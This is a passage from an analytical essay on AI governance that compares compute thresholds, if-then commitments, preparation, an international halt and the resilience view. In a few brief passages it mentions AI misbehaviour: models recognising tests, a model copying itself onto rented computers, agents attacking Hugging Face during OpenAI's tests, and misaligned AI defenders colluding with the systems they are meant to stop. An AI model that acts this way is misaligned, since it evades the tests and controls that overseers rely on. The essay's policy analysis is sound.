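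They may need that power soon, because several developments, including better training methods, are weakening the link between training computation and risk. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year (an invented figure), an ability that now takes 10²⁶ operations would take less than 10²⁵ in a little over two years. Developers can also avoid most of the computation by building on somebody else's model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes *distillation*, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and notes that adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the computation used to train it. California's law partly covers adapted models by adding the computation used for later modifications to that used in the original training run.

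*Inference*, the computation a model uses when it answers a question or carries out a task, is harder to cover. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb. If developers train a model with 10ᵀ operations and give it 10ᴵ times the usual inference, it performs roughly like a model trained with

10^(T + 0.7 × I)

operations. With T = 24 and I = 4, the exponent is 26.8, so a model well below both legal thresholds could perform like one above them. Ord warns against relying on the formula too much. Extra inference helps most with tasks that reward long, methodical reasoning, and many techniques stop helping after a certain point. It is also expensive. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer with 10,000 times the inference costs $100. A company could not offer that to everyone, but an attacker might need only a few very good answers.

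Ord suggests adding a lower threshold for models that developers have trained to make good use of extra inference, though the line would then be less clear. Counting inference itself would be a different sort of rule, because the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI at this stage. Major companies already use the technology behind 15 of them, but none was adequate against a highly capable state running its own models. Watching individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy much more than watching training runs does. (The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.)

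Ansari concludes that thresholds for training computation are useful as a first screen, but not as a whole system of regulation. Scaling laws can justify little more than this, since they give regulators a reason to examine the largest models but not to assume that a smaller one is safe. The EU law accounts for these limits by letting officials designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk and letting developers argue that a model above it is not one.

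### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment depends directly on what a model can do. For example, if tests show that a model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, the developer must protect it from theft and keep it from the public until its safeguards pass further tests. Nobody has to predict when this will happen. The approach suits a technology whose average performance improves smoothly while particular abilities appear with little warning.

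Some forecasting is still needed, because the safeguard has to be ready in time. Suppose that models become dangerous once they can complete tasks that take a human expert 100 hours, and that the safeguard takes a year to build. On the slowest of METR's three trends, time horizons grow by a factor of about 3.6 in a year, so the trigger should be at 28 hours. On the fastest, they grow by a factor of about 17, so the trigger should be below 6 hours. The commitment therefore requires an estimate of how fast models will improve instead of when they will become dangerous, which is easier to make but still uncertain.

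Tests can also show that a model has a dangerous ability more reliably than they can show that it lacks one, because a model may fail if the testers haven't found the right instructions or if it recognizes the test. A commitment based on such tests is therefore a better reason to add safeguards than to go without them.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) objects that a trigger is of little use unless somebody can verify that it has been met. Developers publish quite different thresholds, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. A company's promise also covers only the company's own actions. If a model copied itself onto rented computers, a government would need to know which agency was in charge and whether it could legally order the owner to switch the computers off.

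Companies can also withdraw voluntary promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it dropped that pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Mengesha and colleagues, any slowdown now depends on verifiable measures by its rivals.

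A serious argument for the change is that a pause by a careful company might only let a less careful one overtake it. But every company in a close race can make that argument, so the change removed the promise in the situation where it would have been most useful. This weakens the case for relying on voluntary commitments more than the case for legal ones, because a law can also bind a company's domestic rivals, though not its foreign ones.

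### Preparing for many futures

Mengesha and colleagues think that governments should spend less effort on ranking risks by likelihood. Britain's risk register had an influenza pandemic at the top from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations did not account for a disease like COVID-19, which people can spread without symptoms. Britain's national security assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, including many of the dangers people fear from AI.

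Their alternative comes from research on planning under deep uncertainty. They ask what a government must be able to do in many different futures, rather than which future is most likely. They collected 28 scenarios involving loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks, and chose them to be as varied as possible. For each scenario, raters consider a list of capabilities, such as containing a model already in use, and judge whether each would help, whether a competent government could improvise it, and whether anything else could replace it. Officials can then apply whichever decision rule they prefer, such as favouring capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire.

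In a pilot, the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Governments would need to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. Twelve of the 13 capabilities were indispensable in at least one loss-of-control scenario, so a government with only most of them might still fail.

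The team treats these results as provisional. The method still requires judgements about plausibility, because somebody has to choose the scenarios. Most of the 28 scenarios fit a future of rapid AI progress better than one of slow progress. An American list of emergency capabilities had a similar problem, because 12 of the 15 scenarios behind it involved terrorism.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that AI policy should centre on preparation. They assume that transformative AI is a real possibility within about ten years, that how it will develop is highly uncertain, and that new institutions will take a long time to work well. They reject the precautionary principle partly because it gives little guidance on what to regulate, which was Amodei's difficulty in 2023. They want governments to "prepare to regulate" rather than regulate now, by gathering information from developers,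 protecting whistleblowers, learning to test models, sharing their findings with allies, and writing legal definitions that officials can update quickly.

Taxpayers would bear most of the cost of these policies. Winter and Bullock say the burden on AI companies would be negligible, although one policy on their list, mandatory government testing, could delay a product. They also argue that if transformative AI may arrive soon, almost any measure that slightly improves the odds of a good outcome is worth its cost. That claim is too strong, because officials may not know whether a measure would slightly improve or worsen the odds.

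Scaling laws support Winter and Bullock's assumption that much more capable systems are a real possibility, but not their assumption that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. The plan also works only if officials recognize the danger in time and use their powers. An agency that waits ten years for an emergency may lose its budget and its best staff before one arrives.

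### A halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute considers preparation insufficient and wants the international halt that Yudkowsky and Soares call for in their book. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) makes a related proposal and explains how governments might enforce it. Governments would set hard limits on the computation anyone can use to train or run an AI system. Since only a handful of companies make the specialized chips, governments could have security features built into the hardware and check compliance through the supply chain. The limit on running systems would cover inference, which today's thresholds do not count.

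Aguirre wants to prevent systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and great intelligence, while letting companies go on building powerful tools that lack this combination. He thinks such tools could transform medicine and science. If he is right, his halt would sacrifice much less than one that delayed every AI-assisted cure, and it would be easier to justify by worst-case reasoning. But we can't determine what these tools can do from scaling laws or instrumental convergence.

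Scaling laws are a reason to limit computation in particular, and instrumental convergence is a reason to worry about powerful agents whose goals conflict with human control. To justify a halt, officials would also have to think it fairly likely that developers will produce such agents and that rival countries will obey the limits. Aguirre's case for urgency rests partly on forecasts. In March 2025 he cited predictions that gave artificial general intelligence, by some definition, a 50% chance of arriving within two to five years.

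Better training methods are a bigger problem for a halt than for a reporting threshold. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4 × 10²³ in five years, less than Chinchilla used in 2022. Governments would have to either keep lowering the limit, and so police more and more ordinary computers, or restrict research on training methods as well. Supporters could reply that such research needs large experiments, so the limit would slow it too. That seems plausible, but it is hard to say by how much.

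### The sceptics' case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limits like these would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. By "normal" they mean something like electricity or the internet, which transformed society, but over decades and under human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's effects will lag well behind its abilities, because companies have to turn new methods into products and organizations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. Safety concerns slow adoption further. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They expect organizations to give AI important work only after it has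 proved reliable in less important work. If a robot stole paperclips when asked to fetch them quickly, its owner would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

They therefore call catastrophe from misaligned AI a *speculative* risk, meaning further research might show that the true risk is zero. They oppose *nonproliferation*, any policy that limits how many people can obtain powerful AI, including licences and bans on open models. The knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread, and falling costs would make enforcement steadily more intrusive.

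Even successfully enforced restrictions could do harm, in their view. A few companies would control the technology, and a flaw in one model could affect every product built on it, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only those companies' researchers would have the access that some safety work requires. The restrictions could also deprive defenders of AI tools for finding software weaknesses, while determined attackers trained their own.

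Narayanan and Kapoor prefer *resilience*, which means acting now to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong later. They would protect institutions such as the free press, fund research on AI risks, require transparency from developers of high-stakes systems, and help defenders adopt AI. They consider these policies worthwhile however AI develops. They also favour competition and open models, but more cautiously, and admit that these could make a superintelligence harder to control.

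Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to a halt is stronger than the bare claim that it might backfire, because they explain how it would cause harm. Their confidence in gradual adoption is less convincing, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still taking part in OpenAI's tests, and nobody had decided to trust them with important work.

Narayanan and Kapoor also deserve credit for making predictions that others can check. They expected AI not to do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting world events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity is not quite acting against one's own interests, but the result suggests that human persuaders were further from the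 limit of persuasion than they thought.

### The reply

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, responds to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that the least cautious users determine how fast a technology spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but the group cites a study in which 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. AI companies can adopt their own models even faster. The group expects them to use AI to build better AI, in a loop that will begin within two to ten years and lead to superintelligence. It calls this its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor.

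The group also rejects the category of speculative risk. Narayanan and Kapoor cite nuclear war as a risk that is not speculative, but forecasters also disagree widely about its probability. The middle half of estimates on Metaculus for a nuclear war before 2050 ranges from 16% to 40%. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to take seriously the risk of AI eroding social trust, though nobody has a precise model of how that might happen.

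The paper's main historical example is COVID-19. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. One saw how fast the virus was spreading in Wuhan and expected a pandemic, while the other thought that very bad scenarios seldom happen. The first camp was right, and it needed only a rough regularity about how infections grow. But epidemiologists had many past epidemics to learn from, whereas nobody has seen an AI takeover. The paper also acknowledges that it chose a case in which the worriers were right, and mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet as one in which they were wrong. It concludes only that officials who are very unsure about a danger shouldn't act as if they were certain of safety. The COVID-19 example supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show how much to spend on the danger.

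On resilience, the group points out that AI defenders are no help if they are misaligned too, since they might cooperate with the systems they are supposed to stop. It also doubts that spreading AI widely would make crises easier to manage. It compares this to sanctions, which a government can tighten more easily through a few large banks than through thousands of cryptocurrencies. That argument concerns control in an emergency, but Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about what a few powerful companies or a government might do with AI in ordinary times.

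### Policies both sides could accept

The AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies". Both sides support transparency requirements, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and international cooperation. Many of the measures in *Radical Optionality* would help whether or not AI proves ordinary. Both sides could accept a compute threshold if it were used only to determine which companies must report.

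They disagree more about Amodei's proposal that a government should be able to block a model that fails its tests. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay counts licences to build or distribute powerful AI as nonproliferation, and a power to block releases works much like a licence. The gap on open models is smaller than it looks, because the AI Futures Project does not want to ban them while leaving large companies alone, and it expects those companies' models to become dangerous first.

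When safeguards against superintelligence conflict with openness, Narayanan and Kapoor would for now lean towards openness, while the AI Futures Project would give more weight to the worst case. But Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to be readier to change course if AI develops differently than expected. The two sides could try to agree in advance on what would show that this had happened. For example, governments could require testing of a company's next model if outside auditors found that AI had made the company's research several times faster. Neither side has proposed this rule, and it would work only if the auditors already had access to the company's records.
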